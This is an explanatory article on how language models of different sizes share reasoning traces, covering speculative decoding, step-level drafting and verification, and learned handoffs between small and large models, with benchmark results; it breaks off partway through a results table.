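# How language models share reasoning: handing steps to weaker or stronger models and combining their outputs

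## What does it mean for several models to share one line of reasoning?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The models that do best at mathematics, programming and science write out their reasoning at length before they state an answer. This reasoning is ordinary text, so a second model can read it, check it or continue it. Researchers have let models of different strengths write different parts of one line of reasoning, mostly to save time and money. They have also combined several complete lines of reasoning about the same problem, mostly to get more answers right.

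### Tokens, traces and steps

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, such as a short word, part of a longer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference*, write this draw as x_(t+1) ~ M(x | x_1, …, x_t), where M is the model, x_1, …, x_t are the tokens so far and x_(t+1) is the next token.

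That formula does not depend on who wrote x_1 to x_t. The user's question, a web page, the model's own earlier sentences and another model's sentences all enter as tokens. An unmodified model can therefore continue a half-finished argument from another source the same way it continues its own. It may not continue the argument well, because the probabilities depend on the wording, and two models rarely word things alike.

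A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, before it states the answer. A reasoning step is a short stretch of a trace, usually a sentence or paragraph, that a system handles as one unit. The boundaries between steps are largely a matter of convention. *SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses complete sentences or self-contained logical steps, while *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) cuts at every blank line, since reasoning models tend to leave one between steps. A claim that a small model wrote "half the steps" can therefore mean different amounts of text in different papers.

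The notation for shared traces comes from Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. A model working alone produces r = [r_1, r_2, r_3, …], a sequence of units whose size the researcher may choose. When several models contribute, the trace becomes

r = [r^M, r^M′, r^M″, …]

where the superscript names the model that wrote each unit. This is a mixed-origin trace. The moment at which one model stops and another continues is a handoff; the model that wrote the earlier part is the sender, and the one that continues is the receiver.

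### One problem, worked two ways

Pan and colleagues illustrate turn-taking with a problem from a school mathematics competition. Aya walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop for t minutes. The outing, including the stop, takes 4 hours if she walks at s kilometres per hour and 2 hours and 24 minutes if she walks at s + 2. How many minutes does it take if she walks at s + ½?

In hours, the two facts give the equations 9/s + t/60 = 4 and 9/(s + 2) + t/60 = 2.4. Subtracting the second from the first gives s(s + 2) = 11.25, so s = 2.5 and t = 24. At 3 kilometres per hour the walk takes 180 minutes, and the coffee stop brings the total to 204. A small model working alone wrote 240 − t = 9/s, with minutes on the left and hours on the right. This error affected every later line, including a walking speed of about 0.09 kilometres per hour, and led to an answer of 1,055. A large model working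 alone answered 204.

The two models can also take turns within one trace. The small model drafts the faulty equations, the large model rejects them and writes the correct pair, and the small model resumes. It plans how to solve for s and t and replaces t/60 with a single variable to simplify the algebra. The trace ends with the answer 204. The large model was needed only for the short step of turning the story into equations, and the small model could do the routine work that remained. Handing off part of the reasoning in this way is called offloading, and it runs in both directions. A handoff from a small model to a large one is an escalation, and the reverse is a downshift.

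Combining complete attempts works differently. Suppose five attempts at Aya's problem run side by side, without access to each other. Three end in 204, one in 1,055 because it mixes up the units, and one in 180 because it leaves out the coffee. A majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer, returns 204. An aggregator, a model that reads all five attempts and writes one final answer, would probably return 204 too. It might do so even if only one attempt had been right, because it can read the workings as well as the results.

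If a bad step in a shared trace goes uncaught, every later step builds on it, whichever model writes them. With parallel attempts, an error in one doesn't carry into the others, but five attempts require generating five full traces instead of one. With enough hardware, running all five takes little longer than running the slowest.

Both arrangements differ from choosing one model for a whole question. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) separates query-level routers, which classify the request and pick a model for all of it, from routers that call the large model only for critical tokens or segments. A query-level router would have sent Aya's problem to one model, which would have written the whole solution and returned either 1,055 or 204. Cascades, which try the small model first and pass the question to a larger one when the small model's confidence seems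 low, are a borderline case. *RelayLLM* (2026) interleaves two models' writing and contrasts this with cascades, which it says hand the entire remaining task to the larger model. The two models in a cascade share reasoning only if the larger one continues from the small model's text instead of starting afresh, which produces a mixed-origin trace with exactly one handoff.

(The phrase "expert offloading" also names an unrelated memory technique, which keeps parts of a single mixture-of-experts model in slower memory until a computation needs them.)

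### Why reading costs less than writing

Turn-taking can save time because the large model takes less time to read the small model's text than to write its own. A model processes text very differently when reading than when writing.

Reading is called prefill. All the tokens already exist, so the model can process them together, in one pass of large matrix multiplications that keep the chip busy. Writing is called decode, and it goes one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. The arithmetic for a single token is small. Xia and colleagues explain that most of the time goes to moving the model's parameters from the graphics processor's main memory to the part of the chip that computes. Every decoding step moves all the parameters to produce one token, while prefill spreads the same transfer over the whole passage.

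Akhauri, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *SplitReason*, a scheme in which a small model calls in a larger one for hard steps, give measured speeds for models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters:

| | Prefill (tokens per second) | Decode (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | about 30,000 | about 150 |
| 32B model | about 2,500 | about 15 |

The models were from the Qwen family and ran on A6000 graphics processors with the vLLM serving software. The larger one used two processors. At these rates, the 32B model takes 67 seconds to write a passage of 1,000 tokens and 0.4 seconds to read one. If the small model writes the passage and the large one reads it, the total is about 7 seconds. The large model reads about seventeen times faster than the small one writes, so it can keep pace with the small model's trace.

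Prices differ in the same direction, but by less. In the table of Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a public leaderboard, most providers charge between three and eight times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads. The gap is probably smaller because commercial services decode for many users at once, so one transfer of the parameters yields a token for each of them.

As a model processes text, it stores two sets of numbers for each token, the keys and values, in a key-value cache. It uses them to compute later tokens. Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire text again for every new token. Even with the cache, each decoding step has to fetch the keys and values for all earlier tokens, which is one reason long traces take so much computing time.

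Caches generally don't transfer between different models. In the system of Pan and colleagues, the two models exchange only token identifiers (the text itself), and each maintains its own cache. The receiving model must therefore prefill any text it hasn't yet processed before it can write its first token. At the table's rates, a 32B model would need about 8 seconds to prefill a new 20,000-token trace, long enough to write 120 tokens. If it has been processing the trace from the start, it only has to prefill the newest step. Pan and colleagues find that a check which adds around 70 new tokens takes the large model about as long as writing one or two tokens. Handoffs are therefore fast if both models keep their caches up to date.

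### Speculative decoding

Engineers exploited the gap between reading and writing before long reasoning traces became common. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced speculative decoding, in which a small model writes a few tokens ahead and a large model reads the whole draft in one pass. That pass gives the large model's probabilities at every drafted position, and a rule then determines how much of the draft to keep.

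The algorithm compares the small model's probability for each drafted token, q, with the large model's, p. It keeps the token if q ≤ p and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the distribution proportional to max(0, p − q), which includes only tokens for which p exceeds q. If the whole draft survives, the same pass of the large model also supplies one more token.

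An example with two possible tokens shows why this works. Suppose the small model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, while the large model gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The small model drafts A 80% of the time, and the rule keeps it with probability 0.6/0.8, so A comes out 60% of the time. The rule rejects A in the remaining 20% of cases, and the replacement can only be B. The small model drafts B itself another 20% of the time, so B comes out 40% of the time. These are exactly the large model's probabilities, and the same calculation works for any vocabulary. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) stresses that the result holds however far the draft model diverges from the large one. A poor draft model only makes generation slower.

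The speedup depends on α, the average chance that the large model accepts a drafted token. Leviathan and colleagues show that, if tokens are treated as independent, a draft of γ tokens yields an average of (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) tokens per pass of the large model. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, each pass yields 3.7 tokens but the total arithmetic is 1.63 times as much, because the work on rejected tokens is wasted. In one of their examples, the large model ran nine times to produce a 38-token sentence. With T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, they measured a speedup of two to three times.

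Longer drafts soon stop helping, because the chance that every token in a draft is accepted shrinks exponentially with its length. The yield can never exceed 1/(1 − α), which is five tokens in the example above. Fu and colleagues saw the speedup level off at 1.4 times in one set of measurements on a reasoning model.

In speculative decoding, two models contribute tokens, but the text has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone. The large model therefore never has to build on anything unlike its own writing. Schemes that work on whole steps give up that property in exchange for more speed. *ConfSpec* (2026) observes that many different token sequences can express the same logic, and that a token-by-token test treats the differences as errors. In one of Aya's equations, for example, setting 9/s as a stacked fraction or writing t′ for t/60 doesn't change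 the mathematics. But 9/s + t = 4 is wrong, although it looks closer to the original than the version with the stacked fraction does. A step-level checker has to accept the harmless variants and reject the wrong one. No exact rule like p/q exists for this, so designers rely on a judgement, such as a score from the large model or a measure of similarity in meaning.

We then have to measure how much the looser test reduces accuracy. Fu and colleagues replaced more than half of a 32B model's reasoning steps with equivalent steps from a smaller model, and accuracy typically changed by no more than 2%. This is good evidence that rewording does little harm. It doesn't show what happens when the checker accepts a wrong step, because the replacement steps were equivalent to the originals.

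### Training and tests

Three training methods come up throughout this research. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token. Distillation trains a model on the output of another model, usually a stronger one. Reinforcement learning has the model produce attempts and strengthens the behaviour behind those that score well, for instance by reaching the correct answer. Li and Goyal point out that most models learn to reason alone, so a receiver's training probably didn't cover working with a mixed-origin trace.

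Most of the mathematical results use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which the Mathematical Association of America sets for top scorers in its earlier contests. Contestants have three hours to answer 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. There are two versions a year, so "AIME 2024" as a test for models has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small tests of this kind. A three-point gain in a single run may therefore well be luck, and they treat an average over ten runs as the minimum for a reliable score.

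GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people should not be able to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field scored 65%, and skilled outsiders with unrestricted web access scored 34%. Most papers use the Diamond subset, 198 questions that both expert annotators got right and most outsiders got wrong. Guessing would score 25%.

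The best models now get nearly perfect scores on both tests. The top score was 98.13% on Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) leaderboard in April 2026 and 95.45% on GPQA Diamond that September, and Vals AI no longer runs either test on new releases. The tests are still useful for smaller models, and much of the evidence on shared reasoning comes from studies of those models. Li and Goyal tested 15 of them, whose average scores ranged from 47.5% to 82.6% on a set of mathematics benchmarks that includes AIME.

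The usual programming test has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code and has to produce a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could also reproduce, word for word, the original human fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. So when a large model helps a small one on this benchmark, some of that help may come from having memorized the problem or its fix.

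## How does a small model call in a larger one for the hard steps?

In Aya's problem, the large model wrote only one short step. To do the same on a new problem, a system has to determine, while the small model is still writing, when the large one should take over. Two teams published methods for this in April 2025. In SplitReason, Akhauri and colleagues trained the small model to write a tag where a hard passage begins. *Speculative Thinking* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires no training, in which the large model takes over when the small one writes certain words, such as "wait".

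### Training a small model to hand over

SplitReason assumes that some passages of a trace are much harder to write than others. To find them, Akhauri and colleagues gave 18,000 traces from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public collection of worked math problems, to a much stronger model from DeepSeek. They asked the model to copy out snippets making up the most complex or difficult 20% of each trace. A program then found each snippet in the trace, allowing for small copying errors, and enclosed it in opening and closing "bigmodel" tags. Slightly more of the marked passages came early in the traces than late.

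The small model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek distilled from its far larger R1 model. Supervised fine-tuning on the marked traces taught it to write the tags along with the reasoning, but not reliably. It put less than 1% of its text between tags, and it often got the format wrong or left out the closing tag.

The team therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, using a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, 14 in this case, and each attempt's reward r gives an advantage

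A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. An attempt earned one point for a correct answer, one for the right overall layout and one for tags that were properly nested and closed. It also earned partial credit for using the tags, and part of that credit depended on the share of text between them. That part rose steadily from 0 to 1 as the share went from 0 to 40%, then fell to −1 as the share approached 100%. The 40% target was deliberately high, because a system can always ignore a tag to save time but can't add a missing one. The trained model ended up at about 5%, which earns only 0.125 for the share, and Akhauri and colleagues say the procedure may need more tuning.

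The large model took no part in the training. When the small model wrote an opening tag during reinforcement learning, it also wrote the supposedly difficult passage that followed. This reduced the compute needed for training and lets any larger model serve as the helper afterwards. Tags around an easy passage earned the same reward as tags around a hard one, so whatever the small model learned about difficulty probably came from the marked traces. The reward for correct answers also measured how well the small model did alone, which the team lists as a limitation.

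### Keeping both caches current

While the small model writes, the large one processes the text in chunks of 64 tokens, which keeps its key-value cache nearly up to date. Akhauri and colleagues call this streaming prefill. When the opening tag appears, the small model stops and the large one can start writing almost immediately.

The small model then reads the large model's output in chunks. After each chunk, it predicts what comes next, and if it predicts the closing tag, the large model stops and the small one resumes. This is called controlling prefill. The small model begins and ends every handoff, and the large model needs no modification. In SpecReason, by contrast, the large model checks the small one's steps.

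This setup uses a lot of memory because both models cache the whole trace, and the two ran on separate graphics processors. But the large model is idle most of the time, so it could in principle help with many other questions.

### Does a better helper give a better pair?

Akhauri and colleagues tested the 1.5B model on AIME 2024 with three helpers, all distilled from R1. The helper wrote about 5% of the text.

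| | Score (%) | Pair, measured time (s) | Single model, or pair in simulation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B alone | 17.3 | – | 683 |
| 8B alone | 31.3 | – | 1,934 |
| 14B alone | 52.0 | – | 2,090 |
| 32B alone | 64.0 | – | 3,143 |
| 1.5B with 8B | 44.0 | 1,190 | 749 |
| 1.5B with 14B | 45.3 | 1,640 | 842 |
| 1.5B with 32B | 45.6 | 1,805 | 918 |

Each of the three helpers raised the score by at least 26 points, or about eight problems out of 30, which is too large a gain to be luck. The extra training doesn't explain the gain either, because the trained model scored no better than the original when the team disabled offloading.

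The small model scored only 1.6 points higher with the 32B helper than with the 8B helper, a difference of half a problem, even though the 32B model alone scored twice as high as the 8B model. This is plausibly because the small model still writes 95% of the trace, including everything that builds on the helper's steps. The result would then depend mostly on how well a weak model can use a strong model's reasoning, which is called guidability. But the test is too small to rule out a real difference between the helpers. The scores must be averages over several runs, since a single run can only give multiples of 3.3 points. Even if each score averaged five runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the low end of what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, two such averages would typically differ by about 3 points by chance. A 32B helper that was really 5 points better could easily have shown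 no advantage in this test.

The pair of 1.5B and 8B models also beat both its members, with 44.0 against 17.3 and 31.3, but the 8B model's score looks too low. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own paper, reports 50.4 for the same model on the same test, which is higher than the pair's score. It also reports higher scores than SplitReason does for the other three models: 28.9 for the 1.5B, 69.7 for the 14B and 72.6 for the 32B. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, averaged 64 runs and got almost the same results as DeepSeek for these three: 31.2, 69.2 and 71.8. Something in SplitReason's test conditions seems to have lowered the single models' scores. It may have lowered the pairs' scores too, so we can't directly compare the pair's 44.0 with DeepSeek's 50.4, and we don't know whether the pair would still beat both its members under standard conditions.

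### How much time does it save?

The measured times come from a prototype that doesn't yet overlap reading and writing. The large model starts to read the small one's text only after the opening tag appears, and the small model's checks for the closing tag are also slow. The pair of 1.5B and 32B models still finished in 1,805 seconds, 1.7 times faster than the 32B model alone. In a simulation that overlaps reading and writing, the pair took 918 seconds, which is 3.4 times faster.

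Akhauri and colleagues also give larger speedups, of more than five times in their conclusion and eight to nine times when the large model writes only 1.35% of the text. These follow from the writing speeds in the first section. If the 32B model writes only 13.5 of every 1,000 tokens, the pair needs about 7.5 seconds for them instead of 67, making it about nine times faster. But on the test, the 1.5B model alone was only 4.6 times faster than the 32B model, so no pair could have been five times faster. One likely reason is that small models write longer traces. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, Yang and colleagues found that the same 1.5B model wrote 17,800 tokens on average and the 32B model 12,274.

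### Handing over at random

In the SplitReason experiments, Akhauri and colleagues first tried a baseline with no learning, in which the large model wrote randomly chosen passages making up 5–10% of the text. The most surprising result is that this alone raised the score by as much as 20 points. With learned tags, the score rose by 24 points when the large model wrote 1.35% of the text, and by 28 points when it wrote about 5%.

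Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on knowing which steps were hard. When the larger model wrote a similar share of the text, learned tags scored about 8 points higher than random handoffs, a difference of two to three problems. The better argument for learning where to hand off is that it uses the larger model less. The learned tags gained slightly more with 1.35% of the text coming from the larger model than random handoffs did with 10%. Because the test had only 30 problems, the evidence that placement matters is suggestive but not strong. It is unclear why random handoffs work so well. Perhaps a small model stuck on a bad approach benefits from almost any passage by a stronger one, wherever it comes.

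*MentorCollab* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also consults the large model at random points, but checks its suggestion before using it. At a random quarter of the word boundaries, both models predict the next word. If they disagree, each writes 16 tokens, and either the small model or a small trained classifier picks one continuation. When the small model picks, its prompt doesn't include which model wrote which. The average gain was 3.0 points across 15 pairs of models and three subjects, and the large model wrote 18.4% of the final text.

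The main tests capped answers at 512 tokens, which is too short for a reasoning model. Under this cap, Qwen3-14B alone solved only 1.8% of the competition problems in MATH. With 2,048 tokens, the advantage disappeared for one of the three model pairs that Wang and colleagues tested. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 44.2% alone and 45.4% with checked suggestions from the 14B model, but 56.2% when the larger model took over wherever the smaller one was uncertain.

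### Training with the helper present

*RelayLLM*, from January 2026, includes the large model in the reinforcement learning, which SplitReason left out. The small model writes a command containing a number, the large model writes that many tokens, and control returns automatically. The reward depends on how the whole group of attempts turned out:

- If some attempt succeeded without help, unaided success earns 1.5. Success with help earns 1 minus the share of text the large model wrote.
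- If only attempts with help succeeded, attempts that didn't call the large model lose a point.
- If every attempt failed, those that called the large model earn a small reward equal to its share of the text.

Calling the larger model thus helps only where the small model needs it. Over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 42.5% alone and 49.5% when Qwen3-8B wrote 1.07% of the tokens. With ordinary reinforcement learning and no helper, the small model reached 44.1%, so most of the gain came with the larger model's help. Qwen3-8B alone scored 54.1%.

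*RelayLLM* reports a 6.9-point advantage over random routing, but its random router sends each whole question to one model or the other. Sending 1% of the questions to the large model can raise the average score by only about 0.1 points. Random handoffs within a trace, which did very well in SplitReason, would be a much harder baseline to beat.

A stronger helper didn't improve this system either, and accuracy fell slightly when a larger model replaced the 8B helper after training. Even a 0.6B helper, weaker than the model it was helping, gave better results than preventing calls altogether. *RelayLLM* attributes both results to the small model having adapted during training to one particular helper and to having help at all. That can't explain the flat scores in SplitReason, whose small model had trained without a helper.

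### Taking over when the small model writes "wait"

Yang and colleagues chose their handoff points by looking at how reasoning models change direction. In the 32B model's traces on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, more than 80% of the uses of "wait" came right after a blank line. Traces with wrong answers were much longer than those with right ones and contained more words like "wait", especially in the smaller models. Yang and colleagues conclude that small models reconsider too often and to little effect, and that a large model should step in at these points. The evidence is indirect, since hard problems would produce both longer traces and more wrong answers anyway.

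After each blank line, the software searches the next sentence for cue words. The large model takes over in three situations:

| Situation | Cue | Large model writes |
|---|---|---|
| The small model reconsiders or affirms | "wait", "alternatively", "hold on", "another", "verify", "think again", "recap", "check"; or "yeah", "yes", "final answer", "confident" | 20 tokens |
| Either model starts to check its work | "verify", "think again", "recap", "check" | 125 tokens |
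| The trace has reconsidered too often | more than 15 such sentences | 125 tokens |

In the last case, the software first inserts a sentence that suggests checking for wrong steps. Control always returns to the small model after the fixed number of tokens.

The models were again distilled from R1. The next table shows accuracy in per cent, with average length in tokens in brackets. AMC 2023 has 40 problems from an easier contest than AIME.

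| | AIME 2022–2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B alone | 25.6 (17,800) | 33.8 (7,922) | 83.2 (5,439) | 75.0 (10,461) |
| 1.5B with 14B | 33.3 (16,691) | 38.9 (8,134) | 89.0 (4,527) | 85.0 (7,503) |
| 1.5B with 32B | 32.2 (15,706) | 41.9 (7,612) | 89.4 (4,583) | 80.0 (8,691) |
| 7B alone | 48.9 (13,250) | 45.5 (6,112) | 92.8 (3,975) | 92.5 (6,094) |
| 7B with 32B | 53.3 (13,214) | 52.0 (5,953) | 93.0 (3,768) | 92.5 (5,116) |
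| 14B alone | 60.0 (12,600) | 57.1 (5,763) | 93.8 (3,609) | 95.0 (6,395) |

The large model wrote between 15% and 22% of the text. The 1.5B model improved on every test, and its traces usually became shorter. The 7B model improved on AIME and GPQA but had little left to gain on MATH-500 and AMC. The 32B helper was no better than the 14B one overall, though the two also perform similarly alone. No pair clearly beat its larger member on GPQA, MATH-500 or AMC.

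The 1.5B model's most solid gain is on MATH-500, because 6.2 points there is 31 more problems solved. On AIME, the 32B helper raised the model's score from 23 to 29 problems out of 90, but this gain depended heavily on the list of cue words. When Yang and colleagues cut the list to one word per category, the score fell to 24 problems (26.7%), one more than without help.

SplitReason gained 28 points with the same 1.5B and 32B models, and the large one wrote only about 5% of the text. Even its random handoffs gained more than Speculative Thinking did on AIME. Part of the difference may come from the tests, which share only 30 problems, and from SplitReason's unusually low starting score. The length of the takeovers may also matter, since 20 tokens is often less than a full sentence. When *RelayLLM* fixed every call at 500 tokens instead of 20, average accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.2%, but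 the large model wrote four times as much of the text.

*Speculative Thinking* estimates speeds by counting arithmetic operations. On AIME, it estimates that the 1.5B model with the 32B helper generates 85.8 tokens per second, nearly three times the 30.0 estimated for the 32B model alone. The pair writes longer traces, so the estimated speedup per problem is closer to 2.2 times. Actual times could differ considerably, because arithmetic isn't what limits decoding speed.

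Yang and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no training in long reasoning and rarely writes the cue words. The large model wrote the first 100 tokens of every answer and then a sentence after each blank line. With the 32B version as the large model, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.8% on MATH-500 and from 33.8% to 48.0% on GPQA. The average answer on MATH-500 grew from 802 to 3,016 tokens. This fits Wang and colleagues' warning that direct takeovers make a concise model wordy.

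Nearly all of the gain on MATH-500 depended on those first 100 tokens. Without them the score was 74.2%, even though the large model still wrote a sentence after every blank line. The opening usually restates the problem the way a reasoning model would, so it may help mainly by getting the small model to reason at length. But length alone isn't enough. With a 1.5B reasoning model as the helper, answers on AIME grew from 1,250 to 8,029 tokens, while accuracy fell from 7.8% to 6.7%.

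## How does a large model leave routine steps to a smaller one?

The helpers in the last section mostly raised a small model's score. The schemes in this section let a small model write the easier parts of the trace, to try to match a large model's accuracy in less time. In Aya's problem, the small model tried each step first and the large one checked it. Other systems compare the small model's steps with the large model's own, or don't check them.

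### Keeping steps that score well

In SpecReason, the system behind that example, the large model rates the usefulness of each drafted step from 0 to 9. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 7, the system keeps the step and the small model drafts the next one. Otherwise the system deletes the draft and the large model writes the step itself. The small model's faulty equations for Aya's walk scored 2. Its next two drafts, which built on the corrected equations, scored 8 each.

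Pan and colleagues argue that such a loose check might be enough because the exact wording of a step matters little and reasoning models often notice and correct their earlier mistakes. They also compared the large model's scores on AIME drafts with those of Math-Shepherd, a model trained to grade individual steps of mathematical solutions. The two sets of scores agreed well, especially on poor steps.

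In the main tests, Pan and colleagues paired two large models, QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1-Preview-32B, with two small ones of 1.5 billion parameters, one from DeepSeek and one from Zyphra. On AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, the pairs finished 1.4 to 3.0 times faster than the large model alone, and the small model wrote between 37% and 80% of the steps. They report that the pairs were also 0.4 to 9.0 points more accurate than the large model alone, with every answer limited to 8,192 tokens.

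The threshold sets the balance between speed and accuracy. These results are for QwQ-32B with DeepSeek's 1.5B model, on a sample of each test:

| | Threshold 3 | Threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.4% in 36 s | 63.7% in 69 s |
| AIME | 22.3% in 109 s | 39.3% in 262 s |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.1% in 73 s | 50.7% in 223 s |

A low threshold reduces accuracy by only 4 points on MATH-500, where the small model is nearly as good as the large one, but by about 17 points on the two harder tests. A second control makes the large model write the first steps of every trace, because those steps often set the plan. On AIME, having the large model write the first 40 steps raised accuracy from 33.2% to 37.3% and increased the time from 270 to 293 seconds.

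### How much time does a draft save?

Every step costs the time to draft it and the time to check it. If the large model rejects the draft, it also needs time to write its own version. When the large model accepts a share a of the drafts, the average time per step is

t_small + t_check + (1 − a) t_large

We can set t_large to 1 and measure the other times against it. At the decoding speeds in the first section, the small model writes ten times as fast as the large one, so t_small is 0.1. A check takes about as long as writing one or two tokens, so t_check is roughly 0.05 for a 30-token step.

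If the large model accepts 80% of the drafts, a step takes 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.35, and the pair is 2.9 times faster than the large model alone. If it accepts 30%, a step takes 0.85 and the pair is 1.2 times faster. At an acceptance rate of a = 0.15, the pair is as fast as the large model alone, and below that it is slower. The maximum speedup, when the large model accepts every draft, is 1/0.15, or 6.7 times.

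For the shares of steps that the small models wrote in SpecReason, the formula gives speedups of 1.3 to 2.9 times, close to the measured 1.4 to 3.0. The match is partly luck, because the formula assumes that the trace keeps its length, but the traces that the model pairs wrote were up to 2.3 times shorter than the large model's.

The formula fits a later test much less well. Fu and colleagues ran SpecReason on AIME with DeepSeek's 1.5B and 32B models and a threshold of 9, and the large model accepted 39% of the drafts. By the formula, the pair should be 1.3 times as fast as the large model alone. *ConfSpec* timed the same models at the same threshold and found the pair ran at only 0.82 times the large model's speed. Either the traces grew longer or drafting and checking took about four times as long as in our example.

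Better hardware can also reduce the benefit. Pan and colleagues ran a 70B model on four A100 processors, where it wrote tokens 1.5 times as fast as QwQ-32B had on two A6000s. The small model became only 1.1 times faster on the A100s, so the ratio of t_small to t_large rose.

### Matching the large model's own steps

Lookahead Reasoning, the method of Fu and colleagues, compares steps instead of scoring them. It keeps a drafted step only if it means the same as the step the large model would have written in its place. The large model has to write that step too, but the method still saves time because the large model can write several steps at once.

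The small model drafts up to six steps ahead. Once the first step is drafted, the large model can use it as context to start its own version of the second step while still writing its version of the first. A third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compares each draft with the large model's version. The system keeps the drafts before the first mismatch, uses the large model's step at the mismatch, and starts again.

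Suppose the first two drafts match and the third doesn't. If a draft takes 0.1 and a large model's step takes 1, the large model starts its version of the third step at 0.2 and finishes at 1.2. Working alone, it would need 3 for the same three steps. Fu and colleagues show that, with no limit on how far ahead the small model drafts and no time lost to comparisons, the speedup is

1 / (c + (1 − c)(1 − α))

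where c is the small model's time per step divided by the large model's, and α is the share of drafts that match. With c = 0.1 and α = 0.5 this gives 1.8. SpecReason's formula gives 1.7 for the same values if checks are free, so the two methods are about equally fast when they keep the same share of drafts. But Lookahead Reasoning needs more computing than the large model alone, because the large model still writes every step and some of its versions go to waste. The experiments used four H100 processors: two for the large model, one for the small model and one for the judge.

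Fu and colleagues tested both methods on DeepSeek's 1.5B and 32B models, with SpecReason's threshold set to 9 and a limit of 32,000 tokens. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and HumanEval and LiveCodeBench are programming tests. The figures in brackets are the share of drafts each method kept.

| | 1.5B alone | 32B alone | SpecReason | Lookahead Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.5 | 70.8 | 58.3 (39%) | 69.2 (47%) |
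| GSM8K | 77.6 | 91.8 | 85.9 (93%) | 92.8 (63%) |
| HumanEval | 67.2 | 96.9 | 94.5 (43%) | 95.5 (44%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 9.6 | 63.3 | 57.0 (8%) | 61.2 (35%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 14.5 | 48.9 | 40.6 (25%) | 49.5 (47%) |

(The small model's 9.6% on GPQA is well below the 25% for guessing, so many of its answers were probably unfinished or in the wrong format.)

Lookahead Reasoning stayed within about 2 points of the large model throughout. Equivalent steps can replace more than half of a 32B model's own, as described in the first section, but for this pair, GSM8K and AMC were the only problem sets where more than half of the drafts matched. The speedup was 1.71 times on GSM8K but only 1.14 times on GPQA, where about a third of the drafts matched.

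SpecReason lost accuracy on every test, even on GPQA, where it kept only one draft in twelve. When Fu and colleagues accepted 40% of the drafts at random on AIME, accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 58.3% for SpecReason, which kept 39%. On this test, then, the large model's scores were no better than chance for picking out safe steps. On GSM8K, 93% of the steps received the top mark, so the scores barely separated them.

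This large model may be poor at scoring drafts. At a threshold of 7, it accepted 81% of the AIME drafts, whereas in Pan and colleagues' main AIME results QwQ-32B left only about 41% of the steps to the same small model. A threshold that works for one model can be far too lenient for another. *DREAM-R* (2026), which applies step drafting to questions with images, finds that scores often bunch together or go to extremes, which makes decisions based on a threshold unstable.

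A judge that compares meanings can accept a step that differs in some way that matters, and each extra alternative is another chance for this to happen. When the small model proposed eight alternatives for each step on AIME, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 47% to 74%, but accuracy fell from 69.2% to 64.6% and the system was no faster than the large model alone.

### Switching without checks

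A system can skip checking if it can identify the easy parts in advance. *RelayGen* (Song, Kim and Kim, 2026) looks for words that tend to come before easy text. It measures difficulty by the probability margin, which is the gap in probability between the model's two most likely next tokens. A wide margin indicates easy text.

The method selects switch cues from a list of words such as "wait", "thus", "so" and "verify". The large model solves 40 AMC problems four times each, and a program averages the margin over the text from each of these words to the end of its sentence. A word becomes a cue if its average is clearly above the overall average. In Qwen3-32B's traces, the text after "thus" was often easy, but the text after "so" was not reliably easy, although the two words mean much the same. The selection takes about 100 minutes on two A100 processors and must be done once for each pair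 of models.

During use, the large model writes until it produces a cue. The small model then finishes the sentence and hands control back. Once the reasoning is complete, the small model also writes the final answer. This last handoff seems very unlikely to change the answer. Song and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B write final answers from Qwen3-32B's finished reasoning traces for 728 problems, and 727 matched the large model's own answers.

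The next table shows accuracy in per cent for two pairs, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 88.6 | 31.7 | 37.3 |
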